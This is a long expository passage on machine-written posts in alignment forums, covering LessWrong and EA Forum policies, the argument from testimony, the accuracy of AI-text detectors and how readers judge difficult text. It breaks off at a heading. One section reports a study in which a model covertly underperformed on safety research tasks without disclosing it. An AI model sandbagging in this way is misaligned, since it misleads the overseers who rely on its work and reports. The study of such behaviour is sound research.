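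This rule would require an author to spend at least 30 minutes on a 1,500-word post, which takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Without the rule, an author could generate the post in a minute, and 100 readers would spend a total of ten hours reading it. Moderators cannot see how long an author spent, so the rule works mainly as advice.

The policy also told authors to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant, which moderators could see in a post. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) acknowledges that this clause in effect banned model-written text. The moderators enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

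The 2026 update replaced the clause with a definition. "LLM output" now covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. It doesn't cover text that a model only lightly edited, or facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help and put into their own words. Authors must put LLM output in a labelled block that names the model. Established users' posts now go through the same automatic check as newcomers' posts. The site rejects a post if the text outside the blocks scores above a threshold on its detector, and the moderators decided to lower that threshold.

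The blocks have to inform readers without putting them off. The designers chose a slightly different typeface, and several users said they could not tell where a block ended. Oliver Habryka, who leads the site, replied that a more obtrusive design would discourage authors from labelling their text. His concern is reasonable, since experiments have mostly found that "AI-written" labels lower readers' ratings. But readers who overlook a label get little help from it in deciding how to read the text.

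### Why the EA Forum stopped relying on disclosure

The EA Forum first required authors to state at the top of a post if a model had written part of it. This rule failed in two ways. Some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary statements. Others put little effort into posts that a model had written, but claimed in a note above the text that they had substantially edited and endorsed them.

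Missing disclosures and needless ones both make a disclosure less informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of 100 posts are mainly machine-written. If 24 of those 30 carry a disclosure and 7 of the other 70 carry a needless one, then 24 of the 31 disclosures, or 77%, mark a mainly machine-written post. If only 15 of the 30 carry a disclosure and 21 of the other 70 do, the figure falls to 42%.

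On 3 July 2026, the moderators replaced disclosure with automatic labels. Pangram's detector, which they already used to settle doubtful cases, scores each post, and the site uses the score to put it in one of four bands: no label, partly AI-written, mostly AI-written or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI-written text get no label. Authors can see their label before they publish and can dispute it.

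| Forum and date | Who or what identifies machine text | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, March 2025 | Authors and moderators | Newcomers may not post it; established users must improve it and vouch for it |
| LessWrong, 2026 | Authors, moderators and a detector | Authors put it in labelled blocks; the site rejects posts with too much of it elsewhere |
| EA Forum, before July 2026 | Authors, with moderators checking | Authors disclose it at the top of the post |
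| EA Forum, since July 2026 | A detector, with appeal to moderators | The site labels the post and leaves readers to choose |

The EA Forum's moderators call their labeling policy the liberal option, between banning machine text and leaving everything to karma. The daily reader's complaint came after the labels were introduced and shows one of their limits. The list of all new posts did not display them, so readers had to open a post to see whether it was labeled. Labels also don't indicate whether a post contains an idea, so the moderators still judge individual posts and move poor ones off the front page.

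### The argument from testimony

LessWrong's moderators partly base their rule on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. Its argument has four steps:

1. When people share words, they care about the thinking that produced the words, often more than about the words themselves.
2. As of 2025, no such thinking lies behind text from a language model.
3. Such text therefore cannot do the job that a person's writing does in communication.
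4. People should therefore not share it as if someone had written it, and readers should not read it that way.

TsviBT argues that two identical texts can affect a reader differently depending on how their authors produced them. Readers cannot check most of what other people tell them, so they rely on the author having reached a belief in a way that usually leads to true beliefs. They remember who was right about a subject and trust that person more on it next time. They also ask follow-up questions, which an author can answer only if they had reasons for what they wrote.

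Readers sometimes also need to trace a claim to its origin. In TsviBT's example, David condemns Alice because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. He thinks he has two independent sources, but Bob and Carol both got their information from Eve.

Forum posts could create the same illusion if their writers asked the same model. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that any source endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by four, so two raise the probability to 94%. If both writers repeated the same answer from one model, their posts count as only one endorsement, and the probability should be 80%.

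TsviBT also argues against posting text written by a model. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, the author doesn't know enough to post it. If the author has investigated it, they could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that an author who has investigated could write something better is the weakest of the three, because someone can understand a subject thoroughly and still write about it badly.

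The second step of the argument is the most disputed because it depends on what goes on inside a model. LessWrong's policy does not rely on that step. The moderators say it is enough that someone or something else produced the text, and they compare the practice to plagiarism, which misinforms readers about what the author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim may have to admit that they did not write the sentence and are not confident at all. TsviBT similarly argues that a model's text would not be the poster's testimony even if models had minds.

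This narrower argument is a convincing case for labelling model-written text, but it doesn't show that the text is false or empty. People can testify sincerely to nonsense, as Cohen recognised when he called Balibar an honest thinker, and a model's labelled explanation of a theorem can be full of content. Testimony helps readers detect emptiness less directly, by giving them someone to question. An author may be able to clarify an obscure sentence, but one who took "emotional mass" from a chatbot and can't say how to measure it may have no explanation to give.

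### Neel Nanda's dictated posts

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, objected to the 2026 rule because it would cover some of his popular posts. He often dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. Read literally, the rule would require whole posts of this kind to go in a labelled block. Nanda said readers would take the block as a sign of slop, and that he would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

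The moderators replied that his posts were fine. All four he linked to had scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Habryka said transcription was a different use, which he hadn't considered when thinking about the policy. This answer fits the testimony argument, because the ideas, the order and most of the phrasing came from Nanda. It also suggests the moderators care less about how much a model contributed than the written rule implies. In practice, they ask whether the author stands behind each claim and whether the text reads like a model's.

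Nanda suggested making the first of these the official test, so that authors would declare that they stood by a post as fully as if they had written every word. Habryka said he had roughly this standard in mind but did not trust people to apply it. He said that many new users who make this declaration post slop, and that a number of high-karma users had also misjudged their own AI-assisted text, though less often. He offered to let authors ask the moderators for a second opinion before publishing.

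The update suggests how careful authors could make this mistake. A model asked to edit a paragraph may add qualifications or swap words in ways that change the meaning, and its smooth style makes the changes easy to skim past.

In a discussion on Raemon's page, a user called Dagon argued that the site should grade posts by quality instead of asking whether a model wrote them. Dagon then had Claude Opus 4.6 write a shorter version of the comment from a few fragments, and said they should have posted that version, which would have taken a tenth of the time. Raemon found the model's version nearly empty. It included a recommendation for "a signal of epistemic quality" but no mention that finding such a signal was the whole difficulty, whereas Dagon had originally raised a useful question about why the site welcomes assisted work from junior researchers but not from outsiders. After rereading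 both, Dagon agreed and withdrew much of the original argument. Dagon had not examined the model's version as critically as their own writing because it looked good enough at first glance.

The comparison is unusually direct because the two texts addressed the same point. But everyone involved knew which text was which, and Dagon may have been swayed by the criticism. The moderators' wider claim also rests on experience that could mislead them. One user said they had never noticed good writing that made heavy use of a model. But readers may not notice the model when the writing is good, as apparently happened with Nanda's posts. The moderators have good evidence that many authors overrate their assisted text, but they cannot tell what share do.

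### Writers with English as a second language

A commenter on the 2025 policy had scored over 90 out of 120 on the TOEFL, an English test, and used models to check grammar and technical terms. The ideas were entirely the commenter's own, but the commenter could not guarantee that the result didn't look machine-written. They argued that the policy would filter out good ideas from other cultures on the basis of language. Another second-language writer disagreed and suggested risking a few mistakes or asking a person to read the draft.

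A moderator acknowledged that the policy was harder on these writers but refused an exception, because moderators would have to investigate who qualified and already spent too long on submissions. At worst, the moderator argued, the writers would be back where they were before language models. The moderator gave a similar answer about disabilities. These arguments concern what a small team can manage and leave the complaint that some good ideas will be lost unaddressed.

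The moderator's comparison with the past may be too gloomy, because imperfect English is now a sign that a person wrote the text. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises second-language writers to have a model correct only obvious typos, because LessWrong's readers now distrust a model's style more than broken English. It warns against machine translation for the same reason. This shift helps people who can write rough English, but not those who need a translation to take part. The 2026 rule lets established users post a translation in a labelled block, but a newcomer who does so is still unlikely to get past the moderators.

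### Should only the content count?

Several users of both forums argue that a good post is good whoever wrote it. One defender of the posts on the EA Forum objected that critics had identified them as machine-written without explaining what was wrong with them. The defender summarised a few of the posts, including one about turning an AI tool into a being, whose thesis was that memory and existence over time give rise to selfhood. That thesis may be wrong or unoriginal, but someone could dispute it, so the post was apparently not empty.

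Cohen's advice to criticise the product and not the process supports this view, but somebody has to read the product first. A LessWrong moderator has described skimming and rejecting about a dozen machine-written posts a day in 5 to 15 minutes. If a fair assessment took 15 minutes per post, a dozen would take three hours. If only one in 50 deserved publication, moderators would spend twelve and a half hours reading for each post worth publishing.

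Supporters of judging by content argue that karma limits the harm from posts that are hard to assess, because they attract few votes and so few people see them. This is reasonable for readers who visit only the front page. But a human newcomer's post also starts with almost no votes, and the hard-to-assess posts are driving away the readers who might have discovered it.

The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism's online team doubts that any clear rule against AI-written posts would work, and gives as a counterexample a post about animal-welfare technology. Its two authors spoke their detailed thoughts to a model, which turned them into an essay they might never have written otherwise. Moving poor posts off the front page case by case avoids punishing such authors but makes more work for moderators.

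The disagreement shrinks if readers use a post's origin only to decide what to read first. Once someone has read a post, knowing who wrote it adds little to judging whether it makes a claim. A rule about wording can also miss serious faults. LessWrong's moderators featured a post on solar storms whose author had used a model for research, which the rules allow without a label. A user later reported that an expert had judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main thesis held.

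### Why alignment is exposed

Alignment forums are harder to protect from pseudo-profound text than forums about programming or chess, where readers can run the code or play out the moves. Much of the work on alignment concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that nobody can safely test an advanced system by giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what happens. Researchers have to study proxies, such as whether the system is honest in situations that pose no danger, and then argue that the results are evidence about how it would behave in dangerous ones.

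In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how well people can evaluate it, and alignment includes all three. The easiest to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" work, which has a score to improve. Normal science is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating it through experiments. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people check it mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method.

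| Kind of work | An example from alignment | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Making a model lie less often on a fixed test | Run the test again |
| Normal science | Finding out whether a certain kind of training makes models less honest | Repeat the experiment and look for other explanations |
| Conceptual research | Arguing that a capable AI would resist being switched off | Examine the definitions and each step of the argument |

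Conceptual work can make clear claims, such as "A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test", although a researcher might struggle to establish how often this is true. By contrast, here is an invented sentence in the style of the rejected frameworks: "Alignment emerges when recursive coherence stabilises the value field." It is about as plausible with "destabilises" in place of "stabilises", so by Cohen's test a reader has grasped no claim in it. But on a forum where authors often coin terms for things nobody has observed, a reader might assume that an earlier post defines "value field".

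Even established words can be ambiguous. When researchers say that a model "wants" something or "deceives" a user, they may mean that it has an internal plan or only that its output misleads people. Authors can switch between these meanings without noticing, and a model that imitates their prose can do the same.

Many readers and authors are also new to the subject. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, an earlier notice from LessWrong's moderators, describes an influx of people who came more to discuss AI than for the site's standards of argument. Newcomers have had less chance to learn which terms have settled meanings. Chatbots are also a subject of alignment research, so a conversation with one can easily feel like research.

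A small trial suggests that such text can fool experienced readers too. In March 2023, a user experimented with model-generated writing by posting a critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. The post received some upvotes. A few votes on one post are weak evidence, and readers have since become much more suspicious.

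### The case for expecting help

Despite these difficulties, Carlsmith thinks researchers have a real chance of automating alignment work safely if they start with the parts they can check by experiment or formal proof. They could then use the results to help automate conceptual research. The recent record of computer-checked mathematics makes the part about proofs more credible than it was when he wrote.

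Anthropic has tested AI agents as alignment researchers on tasks whose results can be scored. The agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, without making the model less capable. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest behavior from 60% to 80% would close half the gap.

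On deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the improved model remained safer in a separate audit that used longer conversations. These extra tests matter because a method could raise its score on one test by exploiting a quirk of that test. The results are good evidence that models can do useful alignment research. Scoring results also protects against empty work, because a method that only sounds profound does not improve the score.

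People have to judge whether a test represents the danger they care about, because the score can't show this. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Another example is deciding which lines of research deserve more effort. They argue that automated research could lead to a convincing but badly wrong assessment that an AI is safe, even if no model is trying to sabotage the work. Individual results may contain errors that people tend to miss, and researchers may combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

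A model's review of a conceptual paper is also harder to check when the model reports that it found nothing wrong. If the model points out a missing step, a reader can look at that step, but to confirm that the argument is complete, the reader has to search all of it.

### Poor work without empty prose

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research on making models more capable.

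Deliberate underperformance is a different fault from empty prose, which a person or a model may produce even when writing as well as they can. The underperforming model produced worse work than it could have, but its code or report might still be specific. The errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues are a third problem, because they can occur even when a model is working to its full ability.

Someone who judges a report by its tidy appearance can miss all of these faults, but they need different checks. A careful reader can often expose an empty argument from the text alone, by asking what the claim is and what would follow if it were false. Even a close reading of one report may not reveal that a model held back, because a weak result can also come from a hard problem. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had the same model do matched tasks under two descriptions.

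## What do automatic detectors detect, and how reliably?

Researchers use two main methods to detect machine-written text. A *classifier* scores a single document, while a word-frequency method estimates how many texts in a collection were written with a model's help. Both rely on traces that models leave in the wording.

### How a classifier scores a document

Pangram, which the EA Forum uses to label posts, is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into groups. Its examples were human texts and their machine-written counterparts. It splits a long document into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a verdict.

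GPTZero, another commercial detector, also uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the words are according to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every word 5%, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots usually pick likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. But text by a person who uses common words and simple sentences can also have low perplexity.

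A detector labels a text as machine-written if its score is above a chosen threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that score above the threshold, and the *detection rate* is the share of machine texts that do. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine texts.

### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, checked about 1.2 million papers for words that models overuse, such as "these". Based on the 2018–2022 trend, they expected 33% of abstracts to contain "these" in December 2025, but 50% did.

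In a batch of 1,000 abstracts, that would be 500 with the word instead of 330. The extra 170 suggest that a model helped with at least 17% of the abstracts. The true share must be higher, because some authors who used a model would have written "these" anyway. Even if every assisted abstract contained the word, it would take about 254 of them to raise the total to 500, since the other 746 would contribute only 246. The general formula is:

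share with a model's help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

Here q is the observed share of abstracts with the word and p is the expected share, so the result is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues then repeated the calculation with sets of words, counting abstracts that contained at least one word from the set, and took the highest reliable result. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers had a model's help in December 2025. The 89% figure includes papers in which a model edited only one section.

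This method cannot prove that a particular paper was written with a model's help. If 680 of the 1,000 abstracts had such help, the word "these" would appear in about 394 of them and in about 106 of the other 320. An editor who treated "these" as proof would wrongly accuse 106 authors and miss 286 who had used a model. Rarer words have the same problem. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that a third of the abstracts from before ChatGPT contained at least one word from a list of such markers.

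An earlier method estimates how much of a collection is machine text by comparing it with samples of human and machine text. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 2% of the collection's sentences, about a quarter of the collection is machine text. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Weixin Liang (2026) reports that a method of this kind, which combines many words, had errors below 2.4% when he and his colleagues tested it on mixtures of peer reviews with known proportions of machine text. In practice, nobody knows which models and instructions writers used, so the machine samples may not match their text. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two studies that relied on such samples estimated machine-text shares of 18% and 35% for the same kind of abstracts in early 2024.

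Extending an old trend avoids that problem but assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed the trend. They may instead pick up words from chatbots or avoid words that have become notorious. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used a simpler version of the method and estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were written with LLM assistance. The newer method gives 31% for that year, though from a different set of papers. The minimum is safer, but the higher figure agrees better with surveys in which researchers report their own use.

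### How often classifiers are wrong

Three independent tests used human texts written before ChatGPT, so any of these texts flagged as AI-written was a false positive. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four models write counterparts. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used peer reviews and varied how much a model contributed to them.

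| Text by a human author | Test | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Wrongly flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, fiction and science, about 500 words | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| Six genres, mostly longer than 50 words | Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0.7% |
| Product reviews under 50 words | Jabarian and Imas | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Peer reviews | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1.0% |
| Peer reviews that a model had polished | Saha and colleagues | 3.1% | 3.4% |

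A detector that scores a 0% error rate in a test can still make errors. With no errors in 495 independent passages, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its passages were not fully independent and the uncertainty is greater.

Both detectors also caught nearly all of the plain machine text. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of 297 passages and GPTZero missed two. Jabarian and Imas found that, at a threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of passages and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%, depending on which model wrote them. These rates apply only to undisguised text, because rewriting makes machine text harder to detect.

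Other detectors did worse. Originality.ai, a commercial product, flagged 10% of Epoch AI's human-written fiction as machine-written. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An open-source detector in the same test, trained on the output of a much older model, flagged 95% of the human texts. A good detector can also become less accurate as new models appear. Fast-DetectGPT, the best open-source program in the test by Saha and colleagues, caught every fully machine-written review by two older models but only about 70% of those by a more varied group that included newer ones.

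Even good detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had classified as machine-written and half as human. GPTZero classified 118 of them differently, so at least one detector was wrong about each of those. In nearly every case, Pangram had classified the article as machine-written and GPTZero classified it as human.

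### Text with two authors

Many authors write a draft and have a model improve it, and the right verdict on such a text depends on what the reader wants to know. Some conferences let reviewers use a model to polish their wording but not to write the content. Saha and colleagues imitated permitted polishing by telling models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human reviews while preserving their meaning. Pangram and GPTZero each classified about 3% of the results as AI-written, even though both can also return "mixed". If every reviewer used a model this way, a conference with 75,000 reviews could therefore make about 2,250 wrong accusations.

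In another condition, a model with access to the paper expanded the main points of a human review into a full review. Pangram classified 92.6% of these reviews as AI-written, although a person had made the main judgements. Saha and colleagues therefore suspect that many of the 21% of ICLR reviews that Pangram classified as entirely machine-written had substantial human input.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much higher rates for research abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%, though neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–2015. The difference from the peer reviews may come from how much the models changed the text or from how the studies counted flags. This study used a cutoff score of 0.5, while Saha and colleagues counted only a verdict of "AI". Either way, a flag on a short academic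 text is weak evidence that a model supplied the ideas.

A detector has more text to judge in a long paper. In 2026, the position paper track at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) partly because Pangram had flagged a large share of their segments. If errors in different segments were unrelated, a polished paper would almost never have most of its segments flagged by mistake. But if an author's style resembles a model's, the detector may wrongly flag many segments of the same paper. Saha and colleagues tested only short reviews, so their results don't show how often that happens.

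### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

In 2023, Liang and his colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of TOEFL essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The misclassified TOEFL essays had low perplexity, which suggests that the detectors penalised writers for a limited vocabulary.

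That result describes the detectors of 2023, and the best current ones do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the people who applied before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The rate was not detectably higher for international applicants or for people who had to take an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but Pangram's low rate supports the result. However, with so few false alarms, a small difference between groups would be hard to see, and applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than many people who take the TOEFL.

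Some free tools still mistake non-native speakers' writing for AI text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They also tested professionally edited versions of the manuscripts, and some verdicts changed even though the author and content were the same. Editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study did not include Pangram or GPTZero, and one of its authors works for the company that edited the manuscripts. Still, it shows that AI detectors vary too much for a single answer about bias to cover them all.

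Researchers have studied other groups less. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal reports that people and software mistake autistic writers' prose for a language model's.

Even an unbiased detector can flag one group more often if that group uses language models more. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants. Because its earlier error rates were so low, most of that gap probably reflects a real difference in use.

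### How many flagged posts did people write?

A moderator cannot tell from the false positive rate alone how likely it is that a person wrote a flagged post, because that also depends on how much machine text the forum receives.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Of 1,000 posts on a forum, models wrote 600 and people wrote 400. The detector flags 570 of the machine-written posts and 4 of the human ones. People therefore wrote only 0.7% of the 574 flagged posts.

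Another forum also receives 1,000 posts, but models wrote only 20 of them. The detector flags 19 of those and about 10 of the 980 human posts. People wrote about a third of the flagged posts, although the detector is as accurate as before.

The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates. The highest is close to the rate for polished peer reviews.

| False positive rate | Flagged posts by people, if 60% of posts are machine-written | Flagged posts by people, if 2% are machine-written |
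|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 34% |
| 3% | 2% | 61% |

The strength of a flag as evidence may vary within a single forum. If most machine text comes from new accounts, a flag on a newcomer's post is strong evidence, while the same flag on a long-standing member's post is much weaker. People who post often are also more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, someone who wrote 50 posts without a model would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

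### Can software measure quality instead?

Some tools look for faults in the text, regardless of who wrote it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to define "slop" well enough to measure it. They asked 19 experts in writing, language technology, philosophy and related fields what makes a text slop, and sorted the answers into three themes: how useful the information is, including its density and relevance; whether it is accurate and unbiased; and style, which covers repetition, coherence and tone.

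Three professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and short answers to questions. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's, but the editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop overall. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such scores can look too low when one label is uncommon, but a measure that corrects for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors apparently noticed many of the same weak passages and disagreed about how many a text could have before it counted as slop.

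Automatic measures did little better. The best one used sentence structure. Given one text that people had called slop and one that they hadn't, it ranked the slop higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors but labelled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while people labelled 34%. The models found at most 12% of the texts that people had identified as slop. Newer models may do better, but it would be hard to test any model against people's judgments when people disagree this much.

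Reference checkers perform an easier task. They look up each cited title, author and identifier in a database of publications and flag references that match nothing. An unmatched reference may be to an obscure book or contain a typing error, so a person still has to check it. A match shows that the cited work exists, but the work may not support the sentence that cites it.

Screens for *tortured phrases* look for strange substitutes for technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov coined the name in 2021. These phrases often come from software that swaps words for synonyms to disguise copied text. Nobody who knows the field would write "counterfeit consciousness", so the phrase is good evidence that no competent person read the paper carefully. But language models have learned the usual terms and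 rarely make this mistake.

None of these tools would reliably catch a fluent paper with real references and no argument. An example is a polished version of the "memory gravity" theory that cites genuine work on memory and physics but never explains how to measure "emotional mass".

| Tool | What it examines | Likely result for the "memory gravity" paper |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Wording typical of models | A flag if a model wrote it, and none if a person did |
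| Word-frequency method | Vocabulary across a collection | No verdict on a single paper |
| Slop measures | Density, repetition, sentence structure and similar features | Few faults if the prose is varied and stays on its topic |
| Reference checker | Whether the cited works exist | No fault |
| Tortured-phrase screen | Known substitutes for technical terms | No fault |

Measures of slop come closest to detecting emptiness because they include relevance and coherence, but Shaib and colleagues found no reliable automatic measure of either. Counting the ideas in a passage would not help much, since the "memory gravity" paper makes plenty of statements and lacks only the connections between them.

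### From origin to content

A detector's score for whether a machine wrote a text helps a reader judge the content only if machine and human texts differ in how often they are empty. In the earlier example of an editor with 100 essays, half of the machine-written essays and a quarter of the human ones were empty. A flag from a perfect detector would raise the chance that an essay is empty from 40% to 50%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to 25%. This could help the editor decide what to read first. If the two groups were equally likely to be empty, the flag would not change the chance.

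Flagged text can even be better written than unflagged text. Isley and colleagues used a model to grade the admissions essays, with weights based on admissions officers' ratings. The machine-written essays scored higher on average, so a flag would have been a poor guide to which of these essays were weak. After ChatGPT's release, grammar, style and clarity improved much more than substance did.

The text and the research in a paper can also have different origins. Contaldi expects detectors to be least reliable where a model writes the analysis code and produces the results as well as the prose. A person could write up such results without a model's help, and a detector that correctly classified the prose as human would not show that a model had done the analysis. Conversely, a researcher might spend years on an experiment and have a model write the abstract. Even if the detector were right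 about both papers, a reader would still have to examine the evidence in each.

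## What can a reader do?

To find out whether a difficult text means anything, a reader has to examine its content or find a check that does not depend on how convincing it feels, because detectors can't determine this. Experiments support some of these methods, while others are only sensible advice.

### Explaining a text before judging it

In *Not all bullshit pondered is tossed* (2024), Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang tested whether reflection helps. According to Kara-Yakoubian, people rated some statements, explained in writing what the statements meant and why they had rated them that way, and then rated them again.

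| Experiment | Participants | Statements | Effect of explaining on ratings of the misleading ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | Pseudo-profound sentences and motivational quotations | Lower |
| 2a | 143 | Pseudo-profound sentences and motivational quotations | Lower |
| 2b | 138 | Scientific bullshit and real scientific statements | None |
| 3a and 3b | 130 and 112 | Fake and real news headlines | None |

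Rating the sentences twice is unlikely to explain the drop, since ratings of scientific bullshit did not fall after the same exercise. It is less clear whether people became better at telling empty sentences from meaningful ones. If they also rated the motivational quotations lower, they may only have become harder to impress. Kara-Yakoubian does not report the ratings of the quotations, or how far the ratings of empty sentences fell.

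Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to authorities, such as famous scientists. Even after reflection, scientific nonsense and fake news attributed to them were sometimes nearly as convincing as true statements from anonymous sources. Littrell thinks reflection may help only when readers know something about the subject or when the wording makes them suspicious. It may therefore help less with prose that imitates rigour, because readers often lack the background and the wording can look normal.

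Another kind of explaining seems to work better on technical prose. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) gave people explanations of phenomena such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. Some explanations were circular, only restating that crushing candy can produce light. People found these more satisfying when they included jargon about colliding leptons, apparently because they assumed the jargon supplied the missing explanation.

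Two exercises each removed about half of the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations. In one experiment, 1,026 people rated explanations, tried to answer a follow-up question about each, and rated them again. The complete explanations contained the answers, but the circular ones did not. The questions reduced the advantage from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then had to explain the phenomena themselves, which reduced the advantage from about 1.1 points to 0.5. The standard deviation of the ratings was roughly 1.8 points.

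After people wrote their own explanations, their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with the plain versions rose by 0.13. Explaining might have made people more modest, since Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing can expose people's overconfidence about something unrelated. But modesty can't account for the higher satisfaction with the plain versions.

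The two teams may have reached different results because they set different tasks. Littrell and his colleagues asked people to explain a statement, and someone can reword a fake law of physics without noticing that anything is missing. Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to explain the phenomenon itself, and the jargon didn't help much with that. A reader can do the same with a long essay by putting it aside and trying to explain what it was meant to explain.

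### Can people learn to read more critically?

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in critical-thinking classes with 284 in other philosophy classes. The critical-thinking students learned five rules, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone. They first accepted each rule in an easy case, then practised it on harder ones for the rest of the semester.

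One test question described a law against crime and a 3% fall in crime over the next two years. Students rated how much reason this gave to believe that the law had worked, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The average rating fell from 4.34 to 2.73 in the critical-thinking classes and rose slightly in the others, from 4.54 to 4.65. The classes had large effects on four of the five rules (*d* from 0.91 to 2.01). Among the 94 students who took a different test 16 months later, the effects on those four rules were still large.

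The students' ratings of two well-supported conclusions hardly changed, so they had not simply learned to doubt everything. But the evidence is limited, because the students chose their own classes, one of the researchers taught the critical-thinking classes, and each test had only one question per rule. The tests also used clear statements, so they do not show whether the classes help with empty ones. The classes might still help a reader notice when an essay's conclusion does not follow.

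Training can also make people suspicious of the wrong things. *True discernment or blind scepticism?* (O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan, 2024) compared four ways of countering belief in conspiracy theories among 1,766 participants. Forewarning people about misleading arguments made them less likely to accept implausible theories but no better at assessing plausible ones. Only training that discouraged blind scepticism improved judgement of both. By analogy, a course on pseudo-profound text should include difficult passages that make sense.

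Checking details may also work better than general suspicion. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that examining specific claims, dates and numbers tended to reduce conspiracy beliefs more than teaching general rules of scepticism. The average effect was modest.

### Four questions to ask about a passage

A reader can test a passage's content by asking:

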